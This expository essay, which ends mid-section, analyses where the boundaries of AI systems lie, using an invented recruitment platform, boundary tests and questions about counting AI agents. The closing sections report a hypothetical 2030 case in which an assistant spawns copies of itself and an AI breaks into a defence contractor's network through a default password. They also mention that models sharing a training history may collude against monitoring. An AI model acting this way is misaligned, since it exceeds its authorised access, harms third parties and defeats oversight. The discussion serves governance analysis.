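# AI Systems with Fuzzy and Dynamic Boundaries: Prediction, Understanding, Responsibility and Governance

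## What an AI system is made of and how its boundary becomes unclear

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in everyday use usually consists of more than one program. A hospital or an employer that "uses AI" usually relies on several trained models, ordinary software that carries data between them, staff who read the results, and rules about what the staff do next. Different companies supply the parts, and the parts change after the system goes into service. The boundary problem is the question of which of these things belong to the system, and for how long. It matters because people cannot test, explain, supervise or regulate an AI system well without some idea of what it includes.

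Engineers faced the question of what belongs to a system long before AI. *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* (Kroes, Franssen and colleagues, 2004) traces it to the beginnings of systems theory and uses civil aviation to show why it is hard. Airplanes, runways and luggage belts are plainly part of an aviation system. Pilots and air-traffic controllers are too, and probably also the rules for licensing pilots, since modern aviation could not run without them. If the system includes only hardware, it is no longer obvious what connects a runway to a booking system.

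### System, environment and boundary

Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, define a system as a set of elements (technologies, people, rules) that are connected in some way and serve a shared goal. The system's environment is everything outside it that can affect it or be affected by it. The Open University's *System boundaries*, a teaching text, gives the example of a hospital that connects its patient monitors to its medical records. Software can then check whether a patient's heart problem comes from a drug allergy already on file, which neither system could do alone. The records used to be part of the monitors' environment, but now both are parts of a larger system.

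Glossaries differ on what kind of thing a system's boundary is. SEBoK's *System Boundary (glossary)* (2025), part of a reference work for systems engineers, follows the systems theorist Peter Checkland in defining it as a distinction that an observer makes between what he takes to be the system and its environment. The *boundary* entry from NIST, the American standards agency, describes a "physical or logical perimeter", which sounds more like something that exists independently of the observer. But NIST's longer definition adds that the perimeter usually follows the authorization boundary (roughly, the equipment that an official has approved to operate) and that other kinds of control can set other perimeters, so this boundary also depends on someone's decision. A course text from the Open University goes further and treats every choice about what is inside the system as a design decision,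 so that systems are "in the eye of the beholder".

That phrase can mislead. An observer may draw the line anywhere but does not get to choose the consequences: an engineer who leaves the pilots out of an aviation system will predict its accidents badly. (Which tests should guide the line is a separate matter.)

### Model, agent, system, deployment

The first difficulty in drawing an AI system's boundary is that "AI system" and "AI model" are defined in many different ways. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". A single 2024 memorandum from the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose wording many laws borrow, describes a model in five inconsistent ways, including as a component of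 a system, a representation of something, and any function from inputs to outputs.

Their own proposal is narrow and usable. An AI model is a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture needed to compute with them. An AI system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these parts. An item is part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. A model's weights meet both conditions, as does an adapter, a small block of extra trained parameters that developers attach to a finished model. A database from which the model retrieves documents is part of the system but not the model, and a user's input is part of neither.

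Some parts are hard to classify under this scheme. A filter that screens outputs against a list of forbidden words is a system component, but a trained filter has its own parameters, and Sun and colleagues count it as part of the model only "in some cases". They are also inconsistent about the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model. In their main text, they allow that a stored system prompt can be a core component of the system, but in their summary tables they class it as an input and not a component. The inconsistency is small, but it appears in work that tries carefully to draw this distinction. Companies' use of the terms also varies. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has published "system cards" since GPT-4, whereas Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model.

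An AI agent is software built on one or more models that acts towards a goal with limited human supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, call the existing definitions "nebulous" and decline to add another. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that agentic AI had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025. Sources also disagree about whether an agent is a whole system or a component of one. Sun and colleagues class agents as systems, because an agent combines a model with memory, planning modules or tools. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) defines the agent as a component and "agentic AI" as the system around it. Both views can be right, because a system can be a component of a larger system.

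A deployment is an AI system in actual use, with its tools, data, users and working rules. Two employers can buy identical software and have very different deployments if one tells its staff to follow the software's advice and the other tells its staff to question it.

### Van de Poel's five building blocks

Sun and colleagues' definition of a system includes only the software. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft and a co-author of Kroes, uses a wider boundary, close to what "deployment" covers. He treats an AI system as a sociotechnical system, one that depends on technology, people and social rules together to work. Ropohl, in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, traces the term to labour studies at the Tavistock Institute in London around the end of the 1950s.

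Kudina and van de Poel give a good reason for drawing the system's boundary more widely. When a government agency uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud, the fairness of the result depends partly on whether the algorithm satisfies some mathematical measure of fairness. It also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency worries more about missed fraud or false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal, none of which can be learned from the code. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes a similar point about bias, which can enter through old data and model design but also through office routines and the way people interpret results.

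Traditional sociotechnical systems have three building blocks on this account. Technical artefacts are objects that somebody designed for a function. Human agents use, operate and redesign them. Institutions, in this literature, are rules and not organisations: laws and manuals count, and so do habits that nobody wrote down. Van de Poel adds artificial agents, which are non-human, have no intentions, and can adapt by themselves to what they receive from their environment. He also adds technical norms, which regulate how artificial agents interact with one another and with other technology. (Kudina and van de Poel call these "technical rules".)

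An airline or a power grid adapts through its people. A system that includes artificial agents can also start to behave differently without any person having altered it.

Technical norms also matter because institutions cannot govern an artificial agent directly. An office rule works because people expect one another to follow it, and anyone can break it and face the consequences, whereas a permission setting works by cause and effect. An employer can tell a new recruiter about discrimination law, but for software somebody has to translate the law into code, and the translation may lose something. Designers write some technical norms, and others emerge from the way artificial agents interact.

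Van de Poel defines artificial agents as adaptive, but Sun and colleagues, following the OECD, observe that a model's parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. A scoring model with fixed parameters and no memory will give the same file the same score next month, so under van de Poel's definition it looks more like a technical artefact than an artificial agent. A language model adjusts its output to the conversation while its parameters stay fixed, and it is unclear whether that counts as adapting. The five blocks are probably best read as roles that a piece of software can take on or lose.

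*Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems* (Bisconti, McIntyre and Russo, 2024) argues that AI is new because people now interact with technology, where they used to interact through it. Generative AI produces meaningful content of its own, which circulates like content from humans. The paper builds on Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which treats people, tools and institutions all as actors in one flat network. Kroes and colleagues had already objected that this sort of flattening hinders useful modelling, and the objection seems sound for questions about boundaries. If everything that influences anything is an actor in the network, the network has no obvious edge, whereas the five blocks at least make it possible to identify what kind of thing has moved when a boundary moves.

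### A recruitment platform

The appliedAI Institute, which trains companies in the European Union's AI Act, describes a platform that a large organisation uses for hiring. It has four AI components:

| Component | Who supplies it | How it connects | Risk class under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener, which filters applications | The vendor of the online platform | Runs on the platform | High-risk |
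| Video-interview analysis, which evaluates candidates | A third party | The platform calls it over an interface | High-risk |
| Language-model assistant, which drafts interview notes | The employer's own developers | A plug-in that takes data from the screener and the video analysis | Transparency duties |
| Sentiment dashboard, which summarises candidates' feedback after interviews | Another vendor | Sits inside the platform | Low risk |

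Recruiters use the platform to assess applicants. The other details here are invented but ordinary. The screener ranks every application, and a written rule tells recruiters to open every file regardless of rank. Van de Poel's categories cover these elements fairly easily. The application database and the plug-in are technical artefacts, the recruiters are human agents, and the rule about opening files is an institution. The assistant is the best candidate for an artificial agent, and a permission that blocks its access to salary data is a technical norm. Applicants start out in the environment, because they send in résumés and the platform ranks their applications.

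### Fuzzy and dynamic boundaries

A fuzzy boundary leaves some elements neither clearly inside nor clearly outside, even for someone who knows all the facts. The employer may know which feedback the sentiment dashboard uses, what it summarises and who looks at it. The dashboard plays no direct part in scoring, but every few weeks a recruiter learns from it that candidates found the interviews cold and softens the questions, which changes the answers that the video analysis receives. No further fact would settle whether the dashboard is part of the system that selects applicants, because its influence is real but slight and indirect, and there is no agreed threshold for how much influence makes something part of a system.

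It is harder to decide whether people belong to a system. Kroes and colleagues point out that someone who drives her own car plays two roles. She is part of the transport system as its driver, but not as the user who wants to get somewhere. These roles are harder to separate for a recruiter who decides that a candidate would suit the team, because the same judgement completes the platform's selection and serves the recruiter's own purpose in using the platform.

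A dynamic boundary shifts because parts, connections or roles change after deployment. Kroes and colleagues regard this as a decisive break with traditional engineering, where designers work from outside the system and finish it. The people who work inside a sociotechnical system keep redesigning it, and no central designer controls the result.

Fuzziness and change are independent of each other. The dashboard could stay a borderline case for ten years without anyone altering a thing. Conversely, a boundary can move at a known minute and be perfectly sharp on either side of it. (Sun and colleagues also use the word "fuzzy", but for a different line, the one between AI and ordinary software. Whether the résumé screener deserves the name "AI" is a separate question from whether it belongs to the platform.)

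### Undocumented, disputed and nested boundaries

Three other situations look much the same from the employer's desk. It helps to ask what would settle the question.

Better records would sometimes make a system's boundary clear. Suppose the video-analysis company sends recordings to an outside transcription service that appears in no contract. Every evaluation depends on the service, so it is clearly part of the system, but this part of the boundary is undocumented and the employer doesn't know about it. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) argues that the main governance frameworks, including the AI Act, ask for documentation and traceability but offer no common way to represent the full structure of an agentic system and how it changes. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used AI agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. That figure measures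 only public disclosure. Developers may know what they have not published, and only four of the 30 gave the researchers substantive comments.

A boundary is disputed when different parties each give a clear but conflicting answer about where it lies. The platform vendor might say that its product ends at the plug-in interface and that the customer is responsible for the assistant, while the employer might say that it runs a single recruitment tool. They disagree because their interests differ, not because either lacks facts, so settling the matter takes a contract, a court ruling or a compromise. Kroes and colleagues expect such disputes wherever many stakeholders have their own view of what a system is for and none can impose it on the rest. *Boundary Disputes* (Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 1994) found the line between the "technical" and the "social" problematic in a hospital's information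 system.

A recent example is Clearview AI, an American company whose facial recognition system used up to three billion images. According to Sun and colleagues, regulators held that the system violated privacy rights, and Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues concede that differences in privacy law mostly explain this outcome, so the case better illustrates how parties use a boundary in argument than how a boundary decides an outcome.

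When systems are nested, naming the level is enough to specify the boundary. Kudina and van de Poel mention the banking system, which can mean the world's, one country's, one bank's or one branch's. Similarly, the video analysis is a complete AI system within the platform, which is itself part of the employer's whole hiring operation. Whether the résumé screener is part of the system depends on which of these three is meant, and the answer can be clear for each.

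Kroes and colleagues compare this to Russian dolls but criticise the comparison because the dolls all have the same shape, whereas people and institutions make up more of what keeps a system working towards its outer layers. The comparison also fails for AI because a model can be part of many separate systems at the same time, while a doll can belong to only one set. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, for example, run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

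### Three changes to the platform

Now suppose that the platform goes through three changes in a year, all of them invented.

In March the vendor trains a new screening model and switches every customer to it on a Tuesday night. The trained parameters are replaced, but nobody's role changes and the diagram of the platform remains correct. The model itself has changed, though Sun and colleagues leave open how large a modification must be before the result counts as a new model. They would treat a rewritten system prompt as a change to the system, not the model. The assistant takes data from the screener, so its inputs change too, although no one has modified the assistant. This boundary is dynamic and sharp, because one model replaced the other at a specific moment. If the vendor does not announce that moment, the change is also undocumented for the employer.

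In June the employer's developers give the assistant an email tool so that it can arrange interviews. The tool is a new technical artefact, and it comes with a new technical norm, a check in the code that blocks any rejection message without a recruiter's approval. Recruiters no longer take part in scheduling. The assistant's role changes from drafting notes to one much closer to that of an AI agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a system in which a language model determines at runtime which actions to take, in what order and how many, with email among the possible tools. The assistant now fits that description if it decides for itself whom to write to and when. It might still not meet Staufer and colleagues' stricter criterion, which in practice requires at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

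The email tool also complicates the list of parts. The same agent can take different paths on different runs of the same task, so you can tell from an inventory that the tool is available, but you need a log to tell whether the agent used it in a given case. The applicants' role has also changed, creating a fuzzy boundary that did not exist in May. Their replies now feed back into the assistant and help determine its next step. One could still call them outsiders who supply input, or say that an applicant who negotiates an interview time with the assistant is doing half the scheduling.

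In the autumn the recruiters stop reading low-ranked files. The system keeps the same software but gains an unwritten institution, the recruiters' shared habit of opening only the files at the top of the list. The written rule to open every file still exists, but they no longer follow it. This changes nothing for applicants near the top, but the recruiters no longer take part in decisions about those near the bottom, and the screener now makes rejections it used to only advise on. The recruiters have redesigned the system from within, though they would not have said they were designing anything.

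One Friday in September, a tired recruiter skipped a couple of files, and by December the whole team opened no files ranked below fortieth. An inventory of models, tools and permissions would show no change. Even with a complete log of clicks, which would show the recruiters opening fewer files each week, nobody could identify the day they stopped being part of the decision.

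## Tests for deciding what belongs to the system

Whether the recruiters still belonged to the system in December depends on the test we use. Engineers who study sociotechnical systems have proposed function as the test. Systems theorists look at coupling, which is how strongly a change in one element affects another. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from rewards, look at control. Some philosophers and sociologists reject all such tests because they think nobody can usefully separate people from their technology.

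### Function

According to Kroes and colleagues, a system consists of the elements that its intended function requires and that somebody can design. An airplane needs air as much as it needs wings, but nobody designs the air, so it belongs to the environment. Somebody can design the paint on the tail, but the airplane flies without it, so the paint is excluded too.

They apply the test at three levels of aviation. Landing gear tyres work without people or institutions. An airplane needs a pilot, so the pilot is part of the system, even though engineers can only have pilots trained, not build them. Civil aviation also needs institutions, such as licensing rules. Their table has a question mark in the fourth cell, for systems that need institutions but no people. An automated screener that rejects applicants on its own under discrimination law seems to fit. But if institutions cannot govern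 an artificial agent directly, as Kudina and van de Poel hold, then the screener is bound by a technical norm in its code, and the fourth cell remains empty.

A simpler test is to draw the boundary wherever it suits the task. Engineers at MIT had suggested roughly this, treating law and economics as outside influences for some purposes and as parts of the system for others. Kroes and colleagues ask whose purposes those are. They also warn that convenient boundaries tend to follow the existing division of labour, which may itself be the problem. Suppose that the employer's IT department manages the recruitment software and its personnel department manages the rule that recruiters open every file. If each department draws the boundary around its own work, neither includes the link between the software's ranking and the recruiters' reading, so neither notices when recruiters stop reading the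 files.

If the platform's function is to select applicants for a job, "necessary" has to mean necessary given the current design, since recruiters could in principle read every résumé by hand. The system then includes the screener, the video analysis, its undocumented transcription service and the recruiters, but not the sentiment dashboard. The assistant becomes part of the system in June, when it goes from only drafting notes to arranging the interviews. Selection also needs applicants, but they stay in the environment because the employer doesn't design them.

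These answers are clear, but they depend entirely on how the system's function is stated. Kroes and colleagues raise this objection to their own view. Everyone agrees on what a tyre is for, but an airport's stakeholders disagree about its function. People can also disagree about the function of a hiring system, and the employer's records would look the same whichever function they chose. If the function is to fill vacancies, the rule about opening every file was never part of the system, and nothing went wrong in the autumn. If the function is to fill vacancies after a person has considered every applicant, the rule is essential and the system has been broken for months.

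A system's function can also change over time. Engineers connected Europe's national power grids so that countries could help one another when supplies failed. Governments then opened the electricity market, and traders began using the same lines for everyday business on a scale the grid's designers had not foreseen. When more than 50 million people in Italy lost power in September 2003, investigators pointed to this change of use as one source of the heavy load on the lines. An engineer who defined the system by its original function would have left out the market rules.

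The functional test turns a dispute about boundaries into one about purposes. This is some progress because people can argue about purposes openly, and boundary critique is a method for doing so.

### Coupling

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) offers a way to divide systems without deciding what they are for. He describes many complex systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that elements affect one another strongly within a subsystem and weakly, though not negligibly, across subsystems.

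Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the cubicles all have different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. He draws two propositions from such cases. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

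A smaller case makes the arithmetic visible. Take four components in two pairs, each component with some numerical value. At every step, a component takes on a new value: the average of its own pair with weight 1 − ε, plus the average of the other pair with weight ε. The number ε (epsilon) measures the coupling between the pairs. If the pairs' averages are P and Q, then after one step they are

(1 − ε)P + εQ and (1 − ε)Q + εP.

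Subtracting one from the other gives (1 − 2ε)(P − Q). Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the pairs by 1 − 2ε, so after n steps the gap has shrunk to (1 − 2ε)ⁿ times its original size.

Suppose the first pair starts at 90 and 70, and the second at 30 and 10. The averages are 80 and 20, so the gap is 60. With ε = 0.05, both members of the first pair are at 77 after one step and both members of the second are at 23, so the gap is 54. At this rate, the gap takes about 6.6 steps to halve. With ε = 0.3, the pairs are at 62 and 38 after one step, so the gap is 24, less than half its starting size.

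Now suppose an engineer treats the first pair as a separate system. She would predict that it settles at 80 and stays there, whereas it really drifts towards 50. Her forecast is useful for a while, and the coupling determines for how long:

| Coupling (ε) | Gap remaining after one step | Steps until the gap halves | Full steps for which her error stays within a tenth of the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
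| 0.01 | 98% | 34.3 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 6.6 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.8 | 0 |

At ε = 0.05 she can reasonably treat the pair as a system of its own for two steps, but not for twenty. At ε = 0.3 there is no such period, even if the organisation chart shows the pair as a separate unit. At ε = 0.5 all four components reach the same value in one step, so the division into pairs has no effect. Whether a pair counts as separate thus depends on the strength of the coupling, which is a property of the components, and on two choices of hers: how far ahead to predict and how much error to accept.

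Simon acknowledges that fewer systems count as nearly decomposable if ε must be very small, and that a different threshold gives different subsystems. For example, a threshold just below the strength of the bonds between atoms in a molecule divides a substance into molecules.

The employer could run an experiment to estimate the coupling between the recruitment platform's components, even though they don't average numbers. It could hide the sentiment dashboard from half the recruiters for three months and compare the video-analysis scores of the two groups' candidates. If the scores hardly differ after a week but differ noticeably after three months, the dashboard is outside the system for someone checking this week's interviews and inside it for someone auditing the year.

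Coupling can also run one way, unlike in the example. The assistant takes data from the screener and, as far as descriptions of the platform show, sends nothing back. An engineer can therefore test the screener alone, but she needs the screener to test the assistant properly.

She may also miss some of the coupling if she looks only at the code. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs, describes a program with two AI agents that share a memory. One searches the web and can hand its task to the other, which can send email, subject to an approval rule. Ordinary program analysis follows function calls and the flow of data between variables. It can miss the hand-off and the shared memory because the software framework creates these links. An estimate of ε from an analysis that missed them would be too low.

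There are two further reasons for caution. First, Simon found in his own survey of the economy that consumption has strong links to most other subsystems, so it doesn't fit neatly into any block. The platform's application database may be a similar exception if all the components draw on it. Second, and more seriously, Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, calls near-decomposability "a little optimistic" because the links that cut across subsystems are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. In the four-component example, a weak link always has a weak effect at first because everything is an average. On the platform, however, the recruiters open no file below fortieth place by December, so a change of a hundredth of a point in the screener's score can move an applicant from fortieth to forty-first, and then no person reads the application.

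Cilliers suggests thinking of complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable. That may well be true, but it doesn't help an engineer decide where to draw the system's boundary. It is more practical to look for thresholds of this kind before trusting a small average ε. Simon's evidence came from molecules, economies and office hierarchies, and it is still unclear how many AI deployments resemble them.

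### Control

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a reward. The usual textbook rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. By this rule, even a robot's motors and sensors are part of the environment, because the agent can only send them signals and cannot arbitrarily change how they work. The reward computation is also part of the environment, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task.

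The rule places the boundary where the agent's absolute control ends, regardless of what the agent knows. An agent may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still find it hard to solve. The rule also allows more than one boundary. A driver's actions might be described as pressing pedals, twitching muscles or choosing a destination, and each description puts the boundary in a different place. The researcher determines which boundary applies by choosing a task.

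Under the rule, the recruitment assistant after June is a very small agent. It can choose the wording of an email and the interview time it proposes. It cannot send a rejection without a recruiter's approval, so the approval check is outside it, as are the calendar, the applicants and the screener's data. Taken literally, the rule even excludes the model's own parameters, because the assistant cannot change them, and presumably nobody intends that. The rule works well for finding where an agent's actions end, but it fails as a way to identify the agent's parts.

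We can extend the rule from software to organisations by looking at what the employer controls. The employer can rewrite the assistant's instructions and the rules for recruiters at will. It can't change the screener, even though every selection depends on it, and the vendor replaced the screener in March without asking. The employer also doesn't have absolute control over its recruiters, who stopped following a written rule. A weaker standard, such as "can change with reasonable effort", would be more useful here, but somebody would have to decide what effort is reasonable.

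Control also grows and shrinks. Gupta's *The Agent-Environment Boundary* suggests that the distinction between what an agent does and what it observes can shift as its control and understanding increase. For example, interview times were at most information for the assistant in May, but from June it could propose them using the email tool.

### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

If researchers may place an agent's boundary where their task requires, may they also decide what counts as an agent? Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They start from a definition with four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009): an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of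 that goal. For each condition, they argue, an observer has to make a choice that the system's properties don't determine. Agency requires all four conditions, so whether a system counts as an agent also depends on these choices.

Their premise about boundaries has good support. Jiang (2019) considers a program that learns video games from images of the screen. Programmers usually shrink the images first to save computation. The program plays in exactly the same way whether the shrinking is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. But the optimal value function, a central quantity in the theory, will generally differ between the two descriptions. This function gives the best total reward obtainable after each possible action.

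Still, this premise proves less than it seems to, because an observer who redraws the boundary is arguably describing a different agent. London's population also depends on which boroughs one counts, but once those are specified, it isn't a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument also rests on the other conditions.

To find the source of an action, an observer has to model which variables cause which. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues (2023), whose method for discovering agents in a causal model gives results that depend on the chosen variables. They claim that two plausible choices of variables can lead to opposite verdicts, but they don't work through a case. On the platform, the assistant would be the sole source of every rejection message in a model that omits the recruiter's approval, but not in one that includes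 it. Although the verdict depends on the choice of variables, some choices are better than others. The employer could show that the second model is better by withholding approval for a day and seeing that no rejections go out.

The premise about goals has the strongest logical support. An observer can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. She can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known a formal version of this problem, which is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. To choose between these descriptions, the observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help her predict.

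Interfering with a system rules out many accounts of its goal. If somebody turns the dial to 18, a working thermostat responds and a broken one doesn't. If an applicant refuses Tuesday and an AI assistant offers Wednesday, "arranging an interview" is a better account of the assistant's goal than "sending messages about Tuesday". We still have to judge how much persistence a system must show before we say it has a goal, so some fuzziness remains.

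The premise about adaptation holds up best. It bears on whether a language model with fixed parameters adapts, which van de Poel's definition left open. One can say that it does, because its output changes with the input, or that it doesn't, because the function that maps input to output stays the same. Abel and colleagues hold that either answer is possible until someone specifies which changes count. Once the parties agree on that, whether the model adapts is a question of fact. The assistant adapts to what an applicant wrote a minute ago, but unless it has a memory, it carries nothing over to the next applicant.

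Even if all four premises are true, they support a somewhat narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Some of the premises are only about "many" systems or the existence of certain cases, so there may be other systems on which every sensible frame agrees. Frames can also disagree about a system's individual properties and still agree about whether it is an agent. A brick might have a goal under one frame and adapt under another, but if no defensible frame gives it all the properties of an agent at once, it isn't an agent under any of them.

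Abel and colleagues concede that they have no formal proof and no rule for selecting a frame. They also call the observer's commitments arbitrary, yet suggest that researchers might select frames for predictive power. If some frames predict better than others, the choice between them isn't arbitrary. Their argument does support the more modest demand that anyone who calls the assistant an agent should state the boundary, the goal and the kind of adaptation they have in mind.

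### Inseparability

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond cyborgs*, think the search for a line between people and technology starts from a mistake. They use the word *cybork*, from "cyborg" and "work", for the work that people and machines do together. Following Latour's actor-network theory, they describe this work as a network of actants, meaning anything that acts, human or not. On their view the relations come first, and we pick out separate humans and devices afterwards, mostly for convenience.

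They borrow part of the argument from Martin Heidegger. While a cobbler works, his hammer is an extension of his hand, and he notices it as a separate object only when it breaks. They also object to the term "sociotechnical system" on practical grounds, because it suggests that designers can take the social and technical parts one at a time and that the whole has a stable order. Their counterexample is a medical team that works with AI. The software finds patterns in large amounts of data, the clinicians contribute expertise, ethical judgement and empathy, and the team reaches insights that neither could reach alone. They conclude that designers should create good conditions for such a practice to develop and worry less about specifying its components.

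This approach works well for what happened with the recruiters in the autumn, which no inventory would have shown. Someone who studied shortlisting as a practice by spending a morning with the recruiters would probably have noticed it within the first ten minutes.

Kroes and colleagues objected that flattening everything into one network hides the difference between elements that have intentions and elements that don't, and their objection applies here too. Engineers can model hardware by the laws of nature and the function of each component, but there is no single accepted way to model people. Sociologists tend to explain behaviour by dispositions that circumstances trigger, while economists assume that people choose whatever seems to have the best expected outcome. Anyone who wants to predict or redesign the system therefore needs to know which elements have intentions.

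On the platform, the difference determines how a problem can be fixed. If the employer wants the recruiters to start reading the low-ranked files again, it can ask them why they stopped, give them more time, or persuade them that the files matter. None of this works on the screener, which the vendor would have to retrain or reconfigure.

A language model is harder to classify as an intentional or non-intentional element than the parts of an airport were in 2004, because it takes instructions in ordinary sentences, much as a recruiter does. But this one hard case is not a good reason to give up the distinction, which still works for recruiters and databases.

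Cabitza and colleagues are also too quick to infer inseparability from dependence. The heart can't work without the lungs, yet surgeons operate on one or the other. The paper itself sometimes distinguishes the people from the software. It describes a "loose coupling" that leaves the human element "distinct yet integrally connected", and its medical example assigns different work to the clinicians and the software. The weaker claim that nobody should design or evaluate either side alone is much more plausible, and it is compatible with the functional test, which puts pilots and airplanes in one system. Even Heidegger's hammer supports only a limited version of inseparability, because in his account the tool and its user become distinct when something breaks. People usually ask what belongs to a system after such a breakdown.

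### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the function, coupling and control tests to the recruitment platform in December. For this purpose, the platform's function is selecting applicants, an effect is strong if it shows up in the selection within a week, and control means control by the employer under the strict standard. Inseparability has no column because that test does not classify elements individually.

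| Element | Function | Coupling | Employer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener | In | In | Out |
| Recruiters | In | In for the top forty files, out for the rest | Out |
| Applicants | Out, since nobody designs them | In | Out |
| Sentiment dashboard | Out | Out, though perhaps in over a year | Out |
| Written rule to open every file | Out, or in if every applicant should get a human reader | Out | In |

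The tests conflict most plainly over the screener. Nobody could predict or explain the selection without it, but the employer has no control over it. An employer that defines its system by what it controls will leave out the component that now makes most of the rejections. The applicants' résumés affect the result more than anything else, so a forecast has to include them, but it would be odd to list them as parts of the hiring system when the employer orders an inspection of it.

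These conflicts don't all need the same response. Agreeing on a period and an acceptable error would settle the conflict over the dashboard, and the employer could then run the experiment. Further measurement wouldn't help with the written rule, because that disagreement is about what the hiring process should achieve.

For prediction, coupling is the best of these tests, because people with different purposes can check the same estimate. Its weakness is that it can exclude things an auditor needs to know. The written rule that recruiters must open every file has had no effect since the autumn, so an analyst who includes only what affects the outcome will leave it out of her model, and her predictions will be no less accurate. An auditor who then works from that model will find no mention of the rule, and so no sign that recruiters have stopped following it.

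## Counting AI agents

So far the recruitment platform has had one screener and one assistant, and the difficulty was deciding what else to include in the system. But the employer could run many copies of the assistant at once. If forty applicants are arranging interviews, forty copies of the same language model may be writing to them, each in its own conversation. It isn't obvious whether that is one AI agent or forty. This question rarely comes up with people, because each person has one body, one memory and one set of aims. Copies of a model can share their trained parameters but not their memory, or their memory but not their aims.

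*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in a home in 2030. A user lets an assistant built on a future Claude model improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and works with a group of small, cheap Qwen models that probe the router and survey nearby access points. An Alexa device coordinates with them and soon reports that the connection could be 60% better. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive. The home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An AI got into that network with a default password, which is a federal crime. One log lists a Claude build that nobody claims. A mapping service called MeshBoost says its AIs only relayed data, and the Qwen models stopped running months ago.

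Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there are in this story. The answer depends on the purpose of the count, which here is to find out which copies act together. Anyone who wants to predict, check or penalise the copies needs to know this.

### The aspen grove

*The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 quaking aspens in Utah. The trees are genetically identical and grow from one root system. Counted as one organism, Pando is by some estimates the largest on Earth, at 6,600 tons. But you can cut down one trunk and the rest will stand, which is a reason to count each tree separately. Counting gets harder if somebody plants a clone far away, with its own roots, or grafts on a branch from a genetically different aspen.

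The aspen comparison is useful because it separates shared genes from shared roots. A model's weights (its trained parameters) are like genes, because every copy has them but can't use them to find out what another copy is doing. A shared memory or message channel is more like the roots. The forty scheduling assistants may share only their weights, unless the developers also give them a joint calendar or notes file. The comparison doesn't hold for aims, because one sentence in a prompt can make two copies of a model work against each other, and aspen trunks can't be instructed in this way.

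### Five candidate units

Counting by weights makes the assistant and its seventeen copies one agent. This could be a mistake in a case that Arbel and colleagues describe, where one copy of Claude is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The copies have the same weights but may compete for the same money. It is also unclear how similar two sets of weights must be to count as the same agent. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* (Hebbar, 2024) distinguishes models that come from the same initial training run from models with identical parameters. If a company fine-tunes one model to monitor another from the same base, the pair is one AI by the looser standard and two by the stricter. The company should care about both standards, because a shared training history may make it easier for the two models to collude.

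A count of running instances gives eighteen Claudes. But a single conversation can move between chips and even data centres, so someone who counts the programs running on particular machines will count one conversation as several agents.

Counting by conversation avoids that problem, because the text stays the same wherever the model runs, but it can undercount. Hebbar describes a game in which one model writes the moves of a red, a blue and a green player in a single transcript. If training rewards each colour's moves only for that colour's score, the model has no direct incentive to help green when it writes red's moves. The conversation then arguably contains three actors, although they share much of the same internal computation. Counting by conversation can just as easily overcount. If the forty scheduling assistants all read and write one notes file, they can carry a plan from one conversation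 to the next, and a count of forty doesn't reflect that connection.

Counting agents by role works better in some workplaces. Copies that write code and copies that review it may receive different training, so Hebbar suggests it could be useful to treat the two groups as two agents, though he isn't sure how much this matters. The method fails for debate, a safety technique in which two copies of a model argue against each other and a third judges. It counts the debaters as one agent because they have the same role, even though each is trying to beat the other. Kulveit discusses a related unit, the character that a model plays. The same weights could support the polite Claude and a sneaky character he calls Fraud, and developers could probably recreate either one by fine-tuning a different model.

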